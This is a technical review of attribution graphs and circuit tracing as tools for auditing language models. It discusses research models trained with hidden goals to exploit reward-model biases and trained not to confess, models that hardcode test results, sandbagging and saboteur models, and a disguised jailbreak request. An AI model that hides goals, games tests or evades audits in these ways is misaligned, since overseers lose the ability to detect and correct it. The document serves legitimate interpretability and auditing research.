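They also used a graph to correct an error. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but after adding 5 and 9, it multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active multiplication-related feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, Llama finished the addition before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147.

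In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked directly for unfaithful reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. They traced only a few informative tokens in each sentence of the model's reasoning to reduce computation. They then compared the resulting graphs with the model's internal representations of the sentences it had written, and treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness.

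Their method correctly classified 78% of examples from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 68% for Zhao and colleagues' method. On LogicQA, a set of logic questions, it classified 69% correctly, while Zhao and colleagues' method ran out of memory. Its F1 score on LogicQA was 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.59 scored by a language model judging the text alone. The method transferred poorly to and from mathematical problems.

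The labels in this test came from people who looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact. They could not see how Llama had reached its answers, so the scores measure how well the method agrees with careful readers. The method may be worse at detecting reasoning that looks sound but is false, as in the cosine example.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, had a better way to label their examples. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If $a$ is the answer without the hint and $a_h$ is the answer with a hint towards option $h$, they counted the reasoning as motivated when

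$$a \neq h \quad \text{and} \quad a_h = h$$

They counted reasoning as motivated only if the model chose the hinted option and would not have chosen it without the hint. They kept only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, then trained probes to detect motivated reasoning in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the full text, and probes applied after the model had finished reasoning did better. The graph for the cosine problem shows how a hint led to an answer, which a probe can't do. But an auditor who only needs a warning would do better with a probe, which takes much less computation and has worked across several models and types of hint.

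### A model trained to please its graders

The second case study concerns a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built to test auditing methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave the model a secret goal of exploiting biases in the reward models used in training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly discovered these biases in reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) counts 52 biases. For example, reward models were said to prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and to penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

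Marks and colleagues then used finetuning and reinforcement learning to make the model act on some of the biases, and penalized it for mentioning them. During this training, the model also became more likely to act on the biases it had not been trained to act on, and even on new ones described in a prompt. It had evidently learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

### A goal present in every conversation

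Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for this model on pretraining text, including the invented documents, but not on conversations. They found a feature that was active almost only where this text mentioned the Oxford study or the biases.

The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements, formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. It was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That exception makes sense because one of the biases was about poems.

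Five other features showed a similar pattern, though their meanings were less clear. Each was active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the controls.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finetuning had tied the biases to the model's assistant character, so the model represented them in every conversation. They suggest that auditors could find a model's most ingrained traits by looking for features that are active whenever it acts as an assistant. However, the CLT's training data included no conversations, so a feature that represents the Oxford study in documents might represent something else in a conversation. Interventions can test whether the feature affects the model's biased behavior.

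### Suppressing the goal

The researchers made graphs for three biased answers. In the first, a user asked for a one-line poem, and the model added a second rhyme about the task of writing it, as it did in about 85% of its responses. In the second, a user asked about top law schools, and the model ended its list with a reminder to call 9-1-1 to report crimes. In other responses to the same question, it told the user to vote. In the third, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate".

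In each graph, features for conversations with an assistant fed into the features for the biases, which combined with features for the topic, such as poetry or law, to promote the biased answer. The table gives the results of suppressing the bias features.

| Behavior | Trained directly? | Normal result | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a closing rhyme | No | About 48% | About 12% |
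| Reminding the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Reminding the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Recommending chocolate for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The rhyme percentages measure how likely the model was to begin a rhyme at that point in its response. The reminder percentages come from samples of 50 responses.

The rhyme and the emergency reminder are the most informative, because the model was never trained to produce either. If each were a separate habit, we would not expect the same group of features to drive both. This is good evidence that the features are part of a general strategy, which the model applies when the topic fits one of the biases.

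In the chocolate answer, the bias features only weakly promoted the word "chocolate". Stronger paths ran directly to the word from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs. Lindsey and colleagues think that training had made the model recommend chocolate in any recipe, separately from its general strategy. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer in this case, but left the stronger paths in place. A developer who found and removed the hidden goal could therefore still be left with habits that it had helped to create.

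The researchers ran all of these experiments on a research model whose goal they already knew. They also knew about the invented documents, which made the key feature much easier to recognize. Someone without that knowledge would also have to decide which of the model's many outputs to trace. The odd closing rhyme would be a reasonable place to start, but a goal that rarely affected the model's answers might not produce such a clue.

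Lindsey and colleagues say an audit using the method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe.

### Finding the goal without being told

Marks and colleagues had also tested whether people could discover the goal. They gave the model to four teams who did not know its goal or how it had been trained, and three found the goal. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get around the model's secrecy, and searches of the training data.

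The exercise used sparse autoencoders, not attribution graphs. Both identify features, so the exercise gives some support to the idea that looking inside a model helps an auditor. But the training data contained documents that openly described the biases. Auditors might not find anything so revealing in the training data of a model that developed a goal by accident.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many agents. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to its success. However, the researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so it might do less well on an unfamiliar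 model.

Outsiders can now try the exercise too, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. *Diff Mining* shows that auditors may be able to discover these biases with a much simpler tool. The tool looks for tokens whose logits changed during finetuning, and the tokens that stood out included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI". It requires a version of the model from before finetuning, but no transcoder or graph.

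#### Audits of other hidden behaviors

A single model is a narrow test of any auditing tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if one of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

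With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. The researchers did not test attribution graphs, but they did test several other tools that read or change a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. These tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly less successful on average with models trained more strongly not to confess.

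Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 runs to 8. The agent succeeded in 15 runs with the tool for continuing plain text.

The agent did not always reach the right conclusion, even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder identified features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Auditors could have the same problem with attribution graphs, since they have to interpret many features and how those features influence one another.

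Another obstacle is the time and effort needed to train transcoders for each model, which attribution graphs require. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They did not try sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort.

Some audits succeed without any interpretability tools. In a blind test described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The auditor used an automated system to test the models' behavior, then read some of the resulting conversations. This was easier than finding a secret goal because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

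No published blind audit appears to have given auditors attribution graphs. A fair one would compare auditors who had the graphs with others who had only prompts and simpler tools, on models whose hidden behaviors neither group knew. *Pando* (2026) points out that auditors can often get hidden information by questioning a model directly, which makes it hard to tell how much an interpretability tool contributed. Limiting the number of questions would help. The audit would also need to include both models with deliberately implanted behaviors and models whose behaviors arose in ordinary training, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success on the first kind carries over to the second.

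## How much of the computation do the graphs leave unexplained?

An attribution graph explains little, even if its labelled features look sensible, when most of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which represent what the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) failed to reproduce. Researchers measure the unexplained part in several ways. These measures are easy to confuse because each gives a fraction or a percentage, and the published figures come from different models. None of them shows whether the explained part is correct.

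### Reconstruction error and matching tokens

The most basic measure is normalized reconstruction error, which compares the transcoder's estimate of each MLP output with the true output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\|^2\right]}$$

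Here $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the true output, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the average output. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 when the estimate matches the true output exactly, and 1 when the estimate is no better than always using the average.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku CLT, with an average of 235 active features per token. The largest CLT for their 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%, with 88 active features. The method therefore reproduces Haiku, the model examined in the safety case studies, considerably less accurately than the small research model, even though Haiku's CLT has three times as many features.

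The 21.7% error is an average over many texts and layers, so it doesn't mean that the graphs explain 78.3% of what Haiku does. On any given prompt, the missing part may have no effect on the answer or may determine it.

A harsher test is whether the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. The 18-layer model's best replacement did so on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Easier prompts would probably have raised the figure. They give no equivalent figure for Haiku in the text. Haiku's replacement may do worse because its reconstruction error is higher, but this is only a guess.

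Lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a replacement model behaves more like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested a much cruder replacement for the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B, which kept only the most active neurons in each layer and used a trained linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, despite substantially higher reconstruction error. Further corrections lowered the error but didn't bring the probabilities any closer. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct evidently makes little difference to the model's output.

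### Tracing influence back to the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a single graph explains with a replacement score and a completeness score. They compute both from the influence matrix $B$, which they also use for pruning. Every path traced backwards from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, because these are the only nodes without inputs.

The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at the prompt's tokens:

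$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

Here $t$ is the output node and $E$ is the set of nodes for the prompt's tokens. A path to the output counts only if it starts at one of these token nodes rather than at an error node.

The completeness score examines one node at a time. For each node $v$ that receives input, let $f_v$ be the share of that input that comes from features or tokens, not from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

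$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_{v} B_{t,v}}$$

The output node itself has a weight of one.

Suppose a graph has a single feature. The output gets 0.8 of its input from that feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a token and half from a second error node. The only path from the prompt to the output runs through the feature, so the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

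Two nodes receive input. The output has a weight of 1, and 0.8 of its input is free of error. The feature has a weight of 0.8, and 0.5 of its input is free of error. The completeness score is therefore

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

The same graph can thus be 67% complete while only 40% of the influence traces back to the prompt. The difference grows as paths get longer. If every node got 80% of its input from features or tokens, a two-step path would keep 64% of its influence and a four-step path only 41%.

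Graphs built with per-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths than CLT graphs, and each extra step adds another chance of reaching an error node. This probably accounts for much of the advantage of CLTs. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the two graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer graph), but their replacement scores were much further apart (0.61 and 0.37).

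Those scores are for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over a larger set of prompts from ordinary text. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the averages most, and adding features produced large but diminishing gains.

### Scores for open models

Later work gives figures for models that anyone can inspect. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of around 0.8 and completeness of around 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues (November 2026) trained CLTs for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. The table gives their best result.

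| Model | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | 21.7% | Not stated | Not stated |
| 18-layer research model | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Varies | About 20–30% | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 360 | 27.1% | 0.62 | 0.90 |

These figures aren't a fair basis for ranking the models, because the researchers used different prompts, numbers of features and amounts of training. The Qwen CLT, for example, has about 1.2 million features, compared with Haiku's 30 million. But the table does show that a completeness score of 0.90 can occur with a replacement score just over 0.6. For Qwen, over a third of the influence on the output still started at error nodes.

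A high replacement score also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph with every MLP neuron as a node has a score of 1, because it leaves no error. Such a graph would be unreadable. The score is only meaningful alongside the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret them.

Training a transcoder to do better on one measure can make it worse on another. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues finetuned GPT-2's transcoders so that the replacement model's next-token probabilities would be closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, dropping from 0.723 to 0.705. A higher replacement score can also come with less accurate reconstruction. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested three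 kinds of sparse autoencoder on conversations of two to six turns. The one with the highest replacement and completeness scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error per token than a standard autoencoder, at 0.167 compared with 0.162.

*CLT-Forge* trains transcoders on reconstruction error as a stand-in for the replacement score, because training on the score directly gave unstable, noisy results.

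### What pruning takes away

People read pruned graphs, which explain less than full ones. To measure the loss, researchers count everything that pruning removes as error. In the joint review's version, they add each deleted feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token position, then recompute the score.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an invented acronym. The threshold in the table is roughly the share of influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for.

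| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting reduces the number of nodes a person has to interpret from 236 to 55 and lowers completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. That seems a reasonable trade for someone looking for a hypothesis to test, but it would be a poor one for someone trying to rule out a hidden influence, because the deleted nodes could be part of a weak path.

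For a readable graph of a given size, the joint review recommends training the transcoder to have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, then pruning the rest. Relying entirely on pruning, or entirely on a sparser transcoder, gave lower replacement scores.

The diagrams in the Haiku case studies are even smaller, because the researchers selected the parts they considered most interesting and merged them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not calculate how much of the model's behavior such diagrams explain. The diagrams often omit necessary but unremarkable features, such as those that recognize a prompt as a math problem, so a low score might be only weak evidence that the selected part is wrong.

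No one has published a figure for how much of the computation behind Haiku's refusal or its hidden goal the diagrams cover. The evidence for the claims about them comes from interventions, which can confirm that a path matters but don't show what else contributed.

### When error nodes hide the answer

Ameisen and colleagues call the computation that their CLTs miss "dark matter", and one of their examples concerns safety. A user asked Haiku for an office macro, a small program that runs inside a document, to search for passwords. The user disguised the purpose of the request with scrambled letters and irregular capitals. Haiku refused, and its refusal features were active at the start of its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

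Haiku must have extracted enough meaning from the scrambled text to refuse, and the CLT did not capture how. It may have recovered the word "passwords", or it may have treated the odd spelling as suspicious. The graph doesn't show which, though the two explanations imply different responses to a harmless request in the same style.

The researchers were not surprised by the failure, because a CLT learns from typical text and this prompt was very unusual. Jailbreaks often work because they are unusual, so the method is likely to be weakest on many of the prompts that matter most for safety. Zenity Labs' graph of a partly successful jailbreak of Qwen3 1.7B fits this pattern, with a replacement score of 0.28.

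Published averages are probably too favorable for the same reason. Zhuo and colleagues took their 100 prompts from the same kind of text as the training data and kept only those where the model predicted the right token. In both training and testing, they also discarded tokens with extreme activity, though almost all of these were the first token of a passage. These choices are sensible for comparing transcoders, but they make the scores weak evidence of how well transcoders handle disguised requests. It would be more informative to test jailbreaks and other unusual prompts and report a score for each prompt, not only an average.

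Error nodes can also be a problem on ordinary prompts. The joint review, which covered small open models, concluded that in many cases they are "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits.

#### What the errors may contain

Some of the error probably consists of concepts for which the CLT has no feature. Ameisen and colleagues give this as one cause, since even 30 million features may not cover every concept Haiku represents. Some may instead be distortion that the CLT introduces, which wouldn't correspond to any hidden concept. An error node is the difference between two vectors, so we can't tell from it which of these it contains.

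Shabalin and Piotrowski reduced the reconstruction error for Gemma 3 4B without bringing the model's predictions any closer to the original's, which suggests that part of the error is harmless. The disguised request shows that another part can be essential to an answer. Researchers therefore need to know which errors affect a particular answer, and they can't learn this from a single average for the whole model.

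Zhuo and colleagues found that the transcoders' errors are largest in the middle of the network. When they allowed the same number of active features in each of Qwen's 36 layers, the error was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the more abstract features are common in middle layers. The transcoders may therefore be least accurate in the layers where a model represents ideas such as harm, although this combines results from different models.

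#### Slow progress on errors

Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by letting the CLT choose how to distribute its active features among the layers. For each token, their method ranks the features from all layers together and keeps the 360 that would write the most to the model. The CLT learned to use more features in the middle layers and fewer in the last ones. This reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

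The overall gain over a CLT that used ten features in every layer was small. The average error fell from 27.6% to 27.1%, and the replacement score rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but the last nine layers became slightly less accurate.

Larger CLTs help, but the returns diminish quickly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the error falls with the number of features per layer, $m$, according to

$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16}$$

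Doubling the number of features reduces the error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many features, but this is a rough extrapolation because the researchers tested only a fourfold range, from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. Doubling the number of features that can be active at once reduces the error by only about 9% and makes the graphs harder to read.

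### Why the model looked where it did

An attribution graph treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can miss the main step of a computation even when it has few error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

The simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that features for "Sally" at the earlier mention promoted "Sally" at the end, which anyone could have guessed. It doesn't show how the model found the right name to copy, which is the interesting question.

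The same problem arose when Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. It chose option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)". This explains how the letter reached the output but not how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct.

The replacement and completeness scores don't reflect this gap, because influence through frozen attention counts as explained. A graph for the Aunt Sally prompt could therefore score well and still omit everything of interest. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts in which the answer had already appeared, which would rule out this example.

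#### Breaking down an attention score

Kamath and colleagues filled in part of the missing explanation by breaking down the score that an attention head gives each earlier position. Before the head turns these scores into an attention pattern, each one is

$$\text{score}(q, k) = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A sparse autoencoder can write each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error:

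$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying out the score gives one term for each pairing of a query feature with a key feature. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs, plus the terms that involve the constants and errors. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried a given edge of the graph. An edge in a transcoder graph can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the effects passing through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and the graph may be accurate only for inputs very close to the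 prompt. They had also tried two methods that keep the transcoders, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

#### What the attention graphs added

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name combined two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in their effect on where the selected heads attended. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The test is precise because the features could still affect everything else in the model.

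For the question about the war, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on 1945. The researchers could change which option Haiku chose by suppressing those features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. When they tried to trace how Haiku had identified the correct answer, features for 1945 and for the end of the war seemed to contribute. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so their explanation of the attention still had a gap of the first kind.

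The researchers also used the method to study how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the color in the question fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some of the same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

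In a graph with frozen attention, the inputs from "banana" looked very similar for both colors, so a reader could not have seen what made the difference.

#### Attention tools for open models

Several groups have since worked on the same gap, and researchers can now trace attention in at least one open model without building their own tools. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces a model's attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at once. The research group OpenMOSS has combined these heads with transcoders, and Neuronpedia can now use the combination to make graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs include nodes for attention and list the pairs of features behind it. However, replacing the attention layers as well as the MLP layers adds a second approximation that can be inaccurate.

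*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small number of interpretable components in the space where an attention head compares queries with keys. Finding them might reduce the number of feature pairs someone has to inspect.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer tokens. After this training, explaining 90% of the influence carried by attention across ten pruned graphs required about 16 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The simpler graphs describe the retrained model, so a developer would have to train a production model this way to benefit.

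The attention gap has therefore narrowed more than the gap left by error nodes, but the attention gap remains in most available graphs. *CLT-Forge* freezes attention and lists a remedy as future work. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes circuit tracing as replacing only the MLP layers and fixing the attention patterns.

### Features that stay silent

On a typical token, fewer than one in 100,000 of the features in Haiku's CLT are active. The graphs show only these active features, which makes them readable. But a model's behavior can also depend on a feature being inactive because something suppressed it, and the graphs leave such features out.

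Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 from features for a conversation with an assistant and −4 from features for a familiar name. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive and has no node in the graph. The graph therefore also omits the −4 edge, which explains why the model answered. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, who often want to know why a model failed to refuse or to give a warning.

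Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. Comparing two prompts, as they did for Michael Jordan and the "bomb" jailbreak, works well when someone can think of the right second prompt, but is less useful for finding problems nobody has anticipated.

Global weights, the adjusted connections that hold across many prompts, don't solve the problem either. If $V_{ij}$ is the basic connection between features $i$ and $j$, the adjusted one is

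$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always silences feature $j$, the two are never active together, so their adjusted connection is zero and this complete suppression is easy to miss.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Researchers would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones became active. This could reveal suppression without a second prompt, but it would miss cases where several features suppress the same one and any of them alone is enough to keep it inactive.

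The later work on attention helps only a little. Kamath and colleagues' method can show that a pair of features reduced attention to a token, but researchers still have to search for the important cases by hand. The joint review lists as an open question the wider problem of finding the suppressive edges that mattered to a model's behavior.

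## Do the graphs show the mechanism the model really uses?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is built to give the same output as the original model but may compute it by different steps. Similarly, one program can sort a list by swapping neighbors and another by merging sorted halves, and you can't tell from the sorted list which method was used. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between the two models' steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it by disturbing the internal activity of both models and comparing how each responds.

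Even if the replacement model matched the original model's outputs perfectly on ordinary text, that would not show that the two use the same mechanism. A transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function, one that fails on unusual inputs such as jailbreaks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in place of the animal they care about. Findings from the replacement model still have to be checked in the original model.

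### How a transcoder can learn the wrong steps

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a very small example of the problem. The model to be imitated takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly the right features, each of which responds only when one number in the list is positive or only when it is negative.

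Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra feature that activated on this input and produced the whole answer at once. The original model had not memorized the input. The sparsity penalty favors memorization because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. How much the transcoder memorized depended on the strength of the penalty multiplied by how often the input was repeated.

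The answers were still right, but the explanation was wrong. The difference appears in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorizing transcoder, the first three outputs each depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

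This removed the memorized feature, but the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the true Jacobian.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares Jacobians for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the true Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a small set of the model's own neurons (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' match. This is discouraging because transcoders are meant to find concepts spread over many neurons.

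Transcoders seem more faithful than sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers trained both on a model whose true components they knew. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder.

The choice of features can also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares graphs from autoencoders trained with different random seeds. The score for reconstructing one graph from the other was only 0.22 when features were paired one to one, and rose to 0.57 when each feature could correspond to a combination of others. If the same holds for transcoders, a single node is a poor candidate for a real part of the model, and a group of related nodes is a better one.

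### What an intervention can confirm

Researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. They do this with a procedure called constrained patching, which guarantees some of the effects they then measure.

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers. To change a feature, researchers choose a range of layers and calculate beforehand what each MLP output in that range would be with the feature changed. They hold the outputs at those values and let the model compute normally after the range ends. If they added the feature's output at each layer as the model ran, they could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

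Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. The edge from A to B is A's activity times a fixed weight. With attention frozen, suppressing A removes that same amount from B's input, so B's activity must fall if the intervention's layer range ends at B's layer. This would happen even if the original model worked quite differently from the graph. The effects on C and the word do test the graph, because they depend on how the original model's later layers respond to the change.

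An example from arithmetic shows how much such a test can establish. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down, the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the separation between the paths, but the results don't support the explanation that Haiku got the 8 by adding 9 to 9, because suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

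### Testing many features at once

A successful intervention on one path may reflect a lucky choice of example, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order.

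This is good evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter, but the test was lenient in some ways. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right. The researchers also compared absolute values, so the score would not have dropped if a feature inhibited another when the graph predicted the opposite. And they applied each change over the feature's own layer and the next two, so some effects on nearby features were close to automatic.

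In a stricter test, researchers applied the same disturbances at a single token to the 18-layer research model and its local replacement. Some disturbances followed random directions or the directions that features read from, and others came from changing earlier features. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

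A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If the error is relative to the squared size of the true change, it can't be lower than

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

however well the replacement model predicts the size. An error of 0.4 is close to that limit, so one layer on, most of the error probably comes from the direction.

The errors compound over more layers, so the direction gradually gets worse and the size can become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its vectors after a disturbance and the local replacement does not. Larger CLTs reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, but they did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size. Training a bigger CLT is therefore not an obvious way to make it more faithful.

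These results are somewhat at odds with the many successful interventions in the case studies. This may partly be because the case studies use a much less demanding test. They typically change a whole group of features and check whether another group, or the output, moves in the expected direction. A graph can pass that test and still give poor predictions about individual features many layers apart.

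### Strong steering and the choice of layer

The interventions were also often far stronger than anything in the model's normal activity. Setting features to zero frequently changed the output too little, so researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often used several times its typical strength. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc.

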